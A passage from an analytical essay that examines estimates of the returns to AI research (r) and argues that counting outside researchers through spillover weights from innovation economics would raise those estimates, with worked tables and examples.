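Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1 by dividing a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by a threefold yearly increase in research effort. For people, they use growth in total staff at frontier laboratories, taken from the top of the reported range. For experimental computing power, they use an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, rounded down to three. The estimate therefore counts staff only at frontier laboratories but includes chips elsewhere. Because both inputs grow threefold a year, their shares of spending don't affect the result.

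They leave out a third kind of input, the computing power that runs AI systems helping with the research. This input was probably small until coding agents became common, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research input may now be growing much faster than threefold, but they do not know how much laboratories spend on computing power for AI assistance. Including that spending would lower r.

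They use their r of 1 to calculate how useful better AI must be to researchers before progress can sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If r is 1, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point, based on the reported productivity of Anthropic's engineers. They think this estimate is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

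This conclusion depends partly on leaving out outside researchers. The required percentage falls as r rises, and 9% would be enough if r were about 1.7. For r to be that high, research input would have to be growing by about 0.64 log points a year instead of 1.10. If outside effort grows by 0.15 log points a year, it would have to make up about half of total research input to lower the average that much. Someone who accepts the other numbers could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by giving outsiders that much credit, but half is a far larger share than the 6% that would change the conclusion from the OpenAI estimate.

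Tadepalli counts only people, with a baseline growth rate of 0.86 log points a year. That lies between Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 for OpenAI and about 0.88 for AI laboratories, based on Epoch AI data. Efficiency, here mainly the efficiency of running models, grows by 0.92, so the baseline r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. This is lower than the staff-only 1.3 for OpenAI almost entirely because the efficiency figure is lower, since the staff growth rates are nearly the same.

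The table below gives input growth in log points a year. The growth rates for the author and paper counts are approximations worked back from published results, so dividing efficiency growth by them does not always give exactly r.

| Estimate | Who or what counts | Main omissions | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, image recognition | Authors of deep-learning vision papers | Staff who do not publish, other subjects, computing power | 0.64 | 1.44 |
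| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Authors in the field | As above | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| Erdil and colleagues, SAT solvers | Authors in the field | As above | 0.08 | 3.54 |
| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Authors in the field | As above | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Forethought, first report, algorithms in general | US programmers and computer-science graduates | Other countries, computing power | 0.07 | About 4 |
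| Forethought, second report | The vision authors above | As for the vision authors | 0.64 | 1.2 after adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Deep-learning papers on language | Work that is not published, other subjects, computing power | About 0.6 | 1.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | One company's staff and computing power | Everyone outside OpenAI | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier laboratory staff and all AI chips | Outside researchers, AI assistance | 1.10 | 1.0 |
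| Tadepalli | Frontier laboratory staff | Outside researchers, computing power | 0.86 | 1.07 |

The three estimates at the bottom are all close to 1, but they are not independent evidence that the true value is. Tadepalli takes one of two staff growth rates from Ho and Whitfill and, like Cunningham and colleagues, relies on Epoch AI's data about the same few companies. If outside researchers matter, all three estimates are too low for the same reason. Likewise, Forethought's second report is not independent confirmation of the image-recognition result it starts from.

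### Widening Tadepalli's range

To find out which unknowns matter most, Tadepalli also draws 200,000 combinations of six uncertain quantities and checks whether each one meets both conditions for an explosion, the first on r and the second on the share of research tasks AI can do. Of these combinations, 49% meet both. Tadepalli then calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the growth of research input exactly would remove only 11%.

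These percentages depend on the width of each quantity's range. In the simulation, research input growth varies between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year. The top is Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for OpenAI's people and computing power. Tadepalli set the bottom proportionally as far below the baseline as the top is above it, rather than basing it on a measurement of any group. The range therefore allows for some doubt about whether to include computing power, but does not cover a count in which outsiders supply most of the input.

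Tadepalli's appendix gives a much lower growth rate for research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Tadepalli gives no source for this figure and does not use it in the simulation. If it replaced the baseline, r would be 0.92 / 0.21, or about 4.4. The bottom of the 95% range for r would be about 2, so even the slowest plausible efficiency growth in the model would leave r above 1.

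A sector-wide headcount treats an engineer at a small software company as equal to a researcher at OpenAI, so 4.4 is an extreme case. The illustrative numbers from earlier, with 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders, show what happens in between:

| Research input | Input growth | r with efficiency growth of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff only (Tadepalli's baseline) | 0.86 | 1.07 |
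| Outsiders at a weight of 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Outsiders at a weight of 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| Whole sector, counted equally | 0.21 | 4.4 |

Only the first two of these growth rates fall within Tadepalli's range. If the range ran from 0.21 to 1.15 and the rest of the simulation were unchanged, the share of draws in which r exceeds 1 would rise from 56% to about 83%. Research input growth would account for about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of r, up from 15%, and would replace efficiency growth as the largest source of uncertainty about r. Unlike efficiency growth, which affects only the first condition, research input growth affects both.

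This wider range also rests on a judgement, that growth rates near 0.21 are no less likely than those near 0.86. A reader who is confident that outside ideas rarely work at frontier scale has reason to keep the original range. But the simulation contains no evidence about where laboratories get their ideas, so the reader would need that evidence from another source.

The choice of whom to count also affects what Tadepalli says about policy. At the baseline, r is so close to 1 that cutting it by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, so a limit on efficiency gains looks like a modest intervention. If r were 3.0, it would have to be cut by about two thirds, and if it were 4.4, by more than three quarters.

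## Whose efficiency gains the series records

Every efficiency figure comes from a particular set of models, and the people who built those models may not be the people counted in the input series. The law of motion links a group's research to the gains from that research. If the gains come from one group of developers and the headcount from another, their ratio does not reliably measure either group's returns.

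Suppose that over one year laboratory X's efficiency rises from 100 to 200 and laboratory Y's rises from 50 to 300. X gains 0.69 log points and Y gains 1.79, for an average of 1.24. The highest efficiency at either laboratory rises from 100 to 300, a gain of 1.10, because Y overtakes X. Each figure is correct, but dividing 1.10 by the growth of X's staff would credit X's researchers with Y's work.

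Published estimates use four kinds of output series, or records of A over time:

| Output series | Models that supply the data | Researchers who match it |
|---|---|---|
| Best efficiency anywhere | The leading models of the time, from any developer | Staff at all frontier laboratories, plus outsiders whose work speeds up the leaders |
| One laboratory's efficiency | That laboratory's own models | Its staff, plus rivals and outsiders whose work it uses |
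| Average across published models | All models with known scores and computing power | Everyone who trains such models or supplies their methods |
| Catch-up progress | The cheapest models to match an older result | Followers' staff, plus the leaders they learn from |

### The leading models and one laboratory's models

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows which companies are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported in November 2026 that the highest score had grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each held the record at times in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current pace, so the series of highest scores can't be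 credited to one company's staff.

Scores can rise without any gain in efficiency, because training compute for frontier language models has also been growing about fivefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, separates the two effects by estimating how much scores rise with computing power alone. Its main estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 2 to 50. The estimate of computing power's effect is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, so the figure for the whole industry depends on how well one company's models scaled up. Epoch AI's tenfold best guess from February 2026 is newer and also covers training done after the main run, but it is a judgement based on several kinds of series.

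Data on a single laboratory's efficiency are scarcer because companies seldom disclose their training compute. Epoch AI offers a rough comparison for OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a general-knowledge test. The comparison implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year (0.69 to 1.61 log points).

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and included unreleased models, which a public series cannot include. It cautioned that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

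In a series that covers only Anthropic, OpenAI's researchers are outsiders. If Anthropic's staff learn from a rival's release that an approach works, the rival's effort belongs in the research input at some weight, as an academic's might.

### The average across published models

The best-known efficiency estimate covers models from many developers, not just the leading models or those of one company. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. They first gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, then widened it in the conference version to 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.5-fold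 and 64-fold per year.

The research input that matches this series is the effort of everyone who developed these models or their methods, including many academics. A count of authors or papers on language models comes closer to measuring that effort than OpenAI's payroll since 2022 does. According to Epoch AI, however, published estimates of r have relied on this threefold figure, and some of them divide it by the recent growth of frontier laboratories.

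The fitted trend can also show progress when no developer's efficiency has improved, if inefficient developers supply most of the early models and efficient ones supply most of the later models. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho acknowledges assuming in one paper that software quality was the same at all laboratories at any given time, "which is clearly false". Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

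### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match a result already achieved. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured it for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher set a series of capability thresholds and traced the least training compute any model had used to reach each one. The median rate across thresholds was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also uses other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

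Followers have several advantages over leaders. They know that the result is possible, and they may know something about how the leader achieved it. They can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, while using 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

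The rate also depends on who reached the threshold first. A commenter objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used unusually large amounts of computing power for their scores, which made them easy to match with less. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16. Many closed models are missing because outsiders have no good estimate of their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computing power, in which case including it would have made the measured decline less steep.

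*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range for algorithmic progress of 3- to 60-fold a year. The low end is the average across published models, and the high end is catch-up progress. The high end is useful for estimating how soon a small computing cluster could train a dangerous model, which is one of the paper's concerns, but much less useful for estimating the returns to a frontier laboratory's research.

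### Open models divided by closed laboratories

Prices also provide a measure of efficiency in running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They based their efficiency estimate on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to the cost of the hardware. A closed model's price can fall simply because its owner accepts a smaller profit.

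The cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year among open models that offered the best performance for their price. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, the efficiency gain is 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points. The result is sensitive to the choice of models. With all the open models included, the yearly factor drops to 0.85, a slight loss of efficiency, though the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7.

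Tadepalli gives the 1.17 half the weight in the efficiency growth of 0.92 that serves as the numerator of r. The other half is split equally between three estimates:

- 0.99 from Ho and colleagues' language models,
- 0.92 from image recognition,
- 0.09 from a study of older language-model designs, counting only gains that do not depend on the scale of training.

None of the four isolates models from today's frontier laboratories, yet the denominator is staff growth at OpenAI and similar companies. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods differ, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the prices in April 2024. The developers also differ, because most of the people who made the open models cheaper do not work at the companies in the denominator.

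Gundlach and colleagues argue that open models should show roughly the same technical trend as the frontier because they follow it by a few months to a year. This holds if the lag is constant. If the leaders' efficiency triples every year and followers match it exactly one year later, the followers' efficiency also triples every year, so measuring either group's models gives the same trend.

If copying becomes easier, the followers' series overstates the leaders' progress. If the lag shrinks from twelve months to six over one year, the followers cover eighteen months of the leaders' progress in that year, so their efficiency grows by 1.65 log points while the leaders' grows by 1.10. Dividing the followers' efficiency growth by the leaders' staff growth then makes r 50% too high. This overstatement must eventually end, because the lag cannot shrink below zero.

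Catch-up progress can produce a larger error. Suppose a leader trains a model with 1,000 units of computing power and could do it with 333 a year later, when a follower that distils the leader's model needs only 50. The catch-up rate is 20-fold, of which 3-fold is the leader's own progress and the other 6.7-fold comes from copying. If the leader improves 3-fold again the next year and copying still gives a 6.7-fold advantage, the two-year total is 60-fold. The measured rate then falls from 20-fold to 7.7-fold a year, even though nobody's research has changed.

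Distillation can also help a leading laboratory, which can distil its own large model into a smaller one and run more copies on the same chips. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from catch-up estimates, since developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. But distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so a laboratory that wants to advance the frontier still has to produce a better model first.

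Gains measured on open models could also understate the leaders' progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. In one set of experiments described by Epoch AI, replacing an old network design with a modern one cut the compute needed 6-fold in tiny runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If open models use less training compute than the leaders' models, they would gain less from the same discoveries. On competition mathematics, the hardware-adjusted gain in Gundlach and colleagues' data is 8.2-fold for open and closed models together but 3.3-fold for open models alone. They treat such gaps as a sign of price competition, but faster technical progress at the closed laboratories would produce the same gaps.

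A numerator taken from catch-up progress is therefore probably too high, and it could be several times too high. It is less clear whether Tadepalli's 0.92 is too high or too low, because copying would raise it and the leaders' advantage at large scale would lower it.

### Shared and firm-specific efficiency

A frontier laboratory's efficiency comes from both techniques that the whole industry uses and techniques that it keeps secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer, and the remainder to the individual model.

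Progress common to all developers reduced the computing power needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Differences between companies were larger. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of their computing power as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

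Mertens and colleagues also broke down two changes over the period. The first is the rise in the top score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the shrinking of the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a modest threshold. The contributions are in log-odds, a scale on which they can be added:

| Contribution | Rise in the top score | Smallest model to pass a fixed threshold |
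|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Computing power accounts for more than all of the rise in the top score, since GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. Excluding individual-model effects, shared progress makes up 70% of the efficiency gain at the frontier and a little under half among small models.

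These percentages depend heavily on the sample. When Mertens and colleagues restrict it to ten major developers, their coefficients imply shared progress of only about 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from none. Restricting it further to the larger half of those developers' models gives about 50-fold. The analysis also relies on one website's estimates of training compute for many closed models, and it leaves out reasoning models.

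The split is still a reason not to treat one company's staff as the whole input. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year and its staff by 0.85, which gives an r of 1.3. If half of the efficiency gain is shared and the laboratory's own staff produced none of that half, their work accounts for only 0.55, and r falls to about 0.65. Another option is to keep the full 1.1 and count outside researchers in the input. If that lowered input growth to 0.5, r would be 2.2. The first correction estimates the returns to the laboratory's own research while outside progress continues, and the second estimates the returns to everyone's research together. They move r in opposite directions, so an uncorrected r could be too high for the first purpose and too low for the second.

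The split is much less useful for deciding whether to count people outside the frontier laboratories. A technique that OpenAI invents counts as shared progress if everyone else adopts it within months, while a technique that a university publishes counts as OpenAI's own advantage if only OpenAI manages to use it. The method also gives each company a fixed advantage for the whole period, so it counts steady improvement in a laboratory's secret techniques among the individual-model effects. The company contribution to the top score arises only because the record passed from Meta to OpenAI.

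Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest measured advantages, though narrow counts usually leave them out. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about 10 times that of small developers and Anthropic's is about 9 times, but neither advantage is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are well below those of Nvidia and Microsoft. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from compute used to train other models. Its small Phi models are a well-known case of training on synthetic data, which often comes from a larger model whose training compute is not included in the smaller model's total.

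## Weighting outside research by how much of it is used

A single spillover weight treats a training engineer at Nvidia, a professor of robotics and a volunteer who maintains open-source software as equally useful to a frontier laboratory. Since the 1970s, many economists who study innovation in other industries have instead given each outside source of research its own weight, based on how much of that source's knowledge the recipient is likely to use.

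### A firm's own research and everyone else's

Much of this work follows a model from Griliches (1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, a paper that first appeared in 1979. A firm's output depends on ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, on its own research, and on a pool of research by others:

Y = B · X^(1−γ) · K^γ · S^μ

Here Y is output, X the ordinary inputs, K the firm's own research stock, S the pool and B a constant. A 1% increase in the firm's research stock raises output by γ (gamma) per cent, and a 1% increase in the pool raises it by μ (mu) per cent. If every firm in the industry increases its stock by 1%, output rises by γ + μ per cent, so any one firm's results understate the value of research to the industry.

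A research stock is a running total that adds each year's new research and subtracts a fixed percentage of the old as obsolete. At 15% annual depreciation, a laboratory that starts the year with a stock of 400 researcher-years and does another 100 ends the year with 440.

The right depreciation rate depends on the purpose. Griliches expects an industry's stock of knowledge to depreciate more slowly than a firm's, because a firm loses its advantage when knowledge leaks to competitors, while the industry as a whole loses nothing. The industry's rate is better for algorithmic efficiency, because a training technique still saves computing power after every rival has copied it and it no longer earns extra profit.

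The pool is a weighted sum of the other research stocks. Each weight is the fraction of a source's knowledge that the recipient effectively borrows, so it corresponds to w, but with a separate value for each pair of groups. Adding the pool to the recipient's own stock gives a spillover-weighted research stock. A yes-or-no list is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. In the 1992 survey *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) doubts that "in-or-out" modelling is the right approach, partly because a spillover too small to be statistically significant can still matter economically.

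Griliches also distinguishes borrowing ideas from buying goods for less than they are worth. Many industries gained from research at computer companies because competition kept computers cheap, and they gained in proportion to how many they bought. But industries can also learn from each other's research while buying little from each other, as makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments may do.

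Nvidia's faster chips give frontier laboratories more computing power without raising A, so chip design does not belong in I. Nvidia also publishes training methods that raise A, and the people behind them are candidates for the count.

### Measuring closeness with patents

To choose the weights, an economist has to decide which groups are close to each other, and often there is no natural order. Griliches asks whether leather is closer to food or to textiles. In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe proposed using patents. Patent offices sort inventions into technical classes, so a firm's patents show which fields it works in, and two firms working in the same fields are more likely to benefit from each other's results. Jaffe's measure of proximity is the cosine similarity of their patents:

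P_ij = Σ_k (T_ik · T_jk) / √(Σ_k T_ik² · Σ_k T_jk²)

T_ik is the share of firm i's patents that fall in field k. Proximity is 1 if two firms divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. The pool available to firm i is then

S_i = Σ_j P_ij · R_j

where R_j is the research stock of firm j and the sum covers every firm except i.

Three invented research groups show how this works. The table gives their patents in each field and their research stocks in researcher-years.

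| Group | Training methods | Data | Robotics | Research stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Birch | 40 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| Cedar | 0 | 30 | 40 | 500 |

The formula gives the same answer with patent counts as with shares. For Alder and Birch, multiplying their patent counts in each field and adding the products gives 30 × 40 + 40 × 30 = 2,400. The square root of 30² + 40² is 50 for each group, so the divisor is 50 × 50 = 2,500 and their proximity is 0.96. Alder and Cedar overlap only in data, and their proximity is 1,200 / 2,500, or 0.48. For Birch and Cedar it is 0.36.

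Alder's pool is therefore 0.96 × 200 + 0.48 × 500 = 432. Cedar contributes more to it than Birch, despite being half as close, because Cedar has done more research. Birch's pool is 276 and Cedar's is 120.

These figures measure relevance, not use. Alder may use less than 96% of what Birch learns, or none of it if Birch keeps its results secret. Economists estimate separately how much the pool affects output, and that estimate sets the overall scale of the weights. Proximity is also the same in both directions, even though a secretive laboratory can learn a lot from a university that learns little from it.

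Jaffe's formula also assumes that knowledge passes freely within a patent class and not at all between classes, so it would give no credit for an idea from computer vision that improved language models. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, introduced a version that treats two fields as close if the same firms often patent in both. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) updated that study with more firms and later years in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, and found that using this version raises the estimated effect of outside research on a firm's market value by about 60%.

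### Learning from rivals and losing sales to them

Jaffe found that firms with a larger pool of related research patented more, but the pool's estimated direct effect on profit was negative. Competition is a likely reason, since another company's research may teach a firm something useful but may also produce a better product that takes the firm's customers.

Bloom and colleagues separate the spread of knowledge from the loss of business to rivals by using patents to measure how similar firms' technologies are and sales by industry to measure how much their markets overlap. Some pairs of firms use similar technology but serve different customers, while others compete for the same customers with different technology. If both effects exist, a firm's market value should rise with research by firms that use similar technology and fall with research by firms that compete for its customers. Data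 on 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001 showed both effects, and the knowledge effect was larger.

The study put the private return on research at about 21% a year and the social return, which includes gains to other firms, at 55%. Lucking and colleagues, using data on 1,985 firms up to 2015, estimate 14% and 58%. In the newer data, a 1% larger research stock raises a firm's own output by 0.015%, while a 1% larger pool of related research raises it by 0.231%. The median firm's yearly output is 2.345 times its research stock, so the social return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 58%. The private return leaves out the gain to other firms and adds the business the firm takes from its rivals, which makes up nearly three quarters of the 14%.

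Only the knowledge effect belongs in research input when estimating r. Research by competitors lowered a firm's market value in the newer data but had almost no effect on its productivity. Someone who estimated spillover weights from AI companies' valuations could therefore conclude that OpenAI's research hurts Anthropic, even if it makes Anthropic's models more efficient.

### Applying these estimates to AI

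If a product replaces the sum L + w · U in the model, research input grows at the average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by their elasticities. Griliches's survey implies that the elasticity for outside research is between half and double that for a firm's own research. If the same held for frontier laboratories, outsiders would supply between a third and two thirds of research input. The table applies this range and the results of the two later studies to the earlier illustrative growth rates of 0.85 log points a year for laboratories, 0.15 for outsiders and 1.1 for efficiency.

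| Elasticities from | Outside elasticity divided by own | Outside share of input | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches, low end | 0.5 | 33% | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Griliches, high end | 2 | 67% | 0.38 | 2.9 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 4.4 | 82% | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| Lucking and colleagues | 15 | 94% | 0.19 | 5.7 |

All four values of r are above the 1.3 from laboratory staff alone, but they are weak evidence about AI. The elasticities in the table measure the effect of research on firms' sales or output, not on further research. Lucking and colleagues also report effects on patents, a closer measure of new ideas. For patents, the outside elasticity is 4.0 times the firm's own in the older data and 1.7 times in the newer data, which would give an r of 3.8 or 2.7. Most of the firms are manufacturers, and a typical one does very little research compared with the pool around it. A frontier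 laboratory is far more research-intensive, so its own work probably matters much more.

When the elasticities are converted into weights per dollar, outside research counts for less than a firm's own. In the newer data, the average firm had a research stock of $579 million and a pool of about $54 billion. The pool had 15 times the effect but was 94 times as large, so a dollar of it was worth about 0.16 of a dollar of the firm's own research. At the median firm, whose own stock was only $32 million, a dollar of the pool was worth about 0.012. The weight is lower for firms with smaller research stocks because the model assumes diminishing returns to a firm's own research, so the first dollars have the most effect.

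With 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders, a w of 0.012 gives an r of 1.7 and a w of 0.16 gives 4.2. The last row of the table gives 5.7 from the same data. An economist using these results therefore has to decide whether AI laboratories resemble other firms in the elasticity or in the value of a dollar, and the data on other firms don't show which.

### Foreign research and random weights

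Countries also learn from each other's research. *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1993) estimated how much, using data on 22 countries and weighting foreign research by import shares. A country that bought 70% of its imports from Germany and 30% from France would have a foreign research stock equal to 0.7 of Germany's stock plus 0.3 of France's. This foreign stock had a large effect on productivity, especially in smaller countries. Trade partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies.

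Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, tested whether trade explained the result by replacing the real import shares with random ones. Foreign research still seemed to raise productivity. The random shares gave larger effects than the real ones and explained more of the differences in productivity.

In *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?* (1999), Coe and Hoffmaister replied that Keller's weights were not random in the relevant way, because they amounted to a simple average of all the other countries' research plus some random error. When they used a different kind of random weight, the effect disappeared. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2009) confirmed the main results with newer methods and more data, and found that patent protection and legal systems affect how much countries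 gain.

The reply is better evidence for spillovers than for the trade weights, since a simple average seems to have done about as well. When series grow together, changing the weights makes little difference to their average. If research grows by 0.10 log points a year among academics, 0.15 among open-source developers and 0.25 at Chinese laboratories, any weighted average of the three grows by between 0.10 and 0.25. An analyst could therefore choose the weights badly and still get an outside series that fits the record of AI progress.

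### The ability to use outside research, and the delay

Firms differ in how much of the same outside research they can use. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, and argued that it depends on the organisation's own research. Staff who have trained large models can judge more quickly whether a published technique is likely to work and can adapt it to their own code.

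A narrow count can give the right growth rate even when outsiders contribute a lot, because laboratories have limited absorptive capacity. Suppose there is more useful outside research than laboratories can process, and every two laboratory researchers can absorb the equivalent of one more researcher's work. Total input is then 1.5 · L, which grows exactly as fast as laboratory staff, so r is 1.3 even though a third of the input comes from outside. In the earlier formula, w starts at 0.015 and doubles every year as the laboratories learn to use more outside research.

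If a laboratory can already find and test everything relevant, however, hiring more staff does not increase what it borrows. The growth of outside research then matters independently of the laboratory's staffing, as in the calculations with a fixed w. The truth could lie anywhere between these cases and may differ by subject. For example, checking a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) takes large experiments, while downloading a better dataset takes little effort.

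Borrowed research also takes time to have an effect. Griliches suggests that the benefits of a firm's own commercial research peak after three to five years and that little of the knowledge remains private after ten. Spillovers probably take longer, partly because of secrecy, and public research longer still. The economist James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic science took about twenty years to affect productivity in manufacturing.

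A constant delay works like a lower weight. If outside research grows by 0.15 log points a year, the amount three years ago was 64% of today's, so a three-year delay gives a w of 0.1 the effect of 0.064. A twenty-year delay would leave a twentieth of the weight. The delay for AI methods is probably far shorter than in manufacturing, because researchers can read a paper the day it appears online and start testing the technique without building a factory. But ideas that work only with much more computing power may wait years until somebody can afford to try them.

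### Where the weights for AI could come from

Patents would be a poor guide to AI research, since many important methods appear in papers or code, or remain secret. Four other kinds of evidence could show which groups a lab gets ideas from, though each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in technical reports | Whose work a laboratory acknowledges | Undisclosed methods, and ideas too familiar to cite |
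| Overlap in the topics of papers | Which groups work on similar problems | Unpublished research, ideas from distant fields, and whether anyone used the work |
| Staff moves | Where a laboratory's recruits learned their skills | Ideas that spread without anyone changing jobs |
| Code dependencies | Which outside software a laboratory runs | Ideas that staff rewrite in private code |

The knowledge that new staff bring to a laboratory is also only partly a spillover, because the laboratory pays them, and high salaries may cover much of the value of what they know. Payments for licences and contracts may do the same. Lucking and colleagues suggest using records of technology deals to check whether a firm has paid for part of the benefit it gets from another firm's research. In AI, such records could help separate data that laboratories buy from data they download for free.

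Turning any of this evidence into a weight also requires the size of each group. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its technical report cites 30 papers by its own staff and 60 by academics. Academics get twice as many citations, but if there are 45,000 of them, each gets far fewer:

w = (60 / 45,000) / (30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

Secrecy can bias this figure in either direction. The correct weight would be half as large if the report left out another 30 techniques developed by the laboratory's staff, and twice as large if it left out 60 academic techniques instead. The calculation also values every citation equally, so a minor dataset counts as much as the design of the whole model.

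### An illustrative table of weights

The following weights are invented. Each is the value of one researcher in the column's group to an organisation in the row's group, relative to one of that organisation's own researchers. Where the row and column are the same, the weight is for researchers at other organisations of the same kind.

| Used by | Frontier laboratories | Other companies | Academics | Open-source developers | Chinese laboratories |
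|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier laboratory | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Another company | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| An academic group | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| An open-source project | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A Chinese laboratory | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These weights can differ by direction, unlike Jaffe's proximities, which are the same both ways. Open-source developers share their code, so they get more from each other than from frontier laboratories. The weight for other companies is low because most of their research is on other subjects. Griliches similarly argues that a small, specialised computer firm would benefit from IBM's research much less than IBM's total research budget suggests.

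In the example below, one frontier laboratory has 1,000 researchers, its rivals have 2,000, and the other four groups have 100,000 between them. The table assumes that the groups do not overlap and that no research is delayed. For simplicity, it uses current researchers instead of accumulated stocks, since the two grow at the same rate when growth is steady.

| Source | Researchers | Weight | Weighted input | Growth (log points a year) |
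|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.85 |
| Rival frontier laboratories | 2,000 | 0.20 | 400 | 0.85 |
| Other companies | 40,000 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Academics | 45,000 | 0.01 | 450 | 0.10 |
| Open-source developers | 5,000 | 0.04 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Chinese laboratories | 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.25 |
| Total | 103,000 | | 2,550 | 0.54 |

The laboratory's own staff supply 39% of its research input, its rivals 16% and the other four groups 45%. This input grows by 0.54 a year in log points, so if the laboratory's efficiency grows by 1.1, r is 2.0.

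The result depends mostly on the combined contribution of the four slower-growing groups. Halving all four of their weights lowers r to 1.7, and doubling them raises it to 2.6. How the credit is divided among them matters much less. If the same 1,150 units of input came entirely from academics, r would be 2.1, and if they came entirely from Chinese laboratories, it would be 1.9. Estimating r therefore doesn't require an accurate division of credit among outsiders, provided that the total is about right. Predicting the effect of cutting university funding, however, would require a good estimate of academics' contribution.

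### Why the weights are hard to estimate

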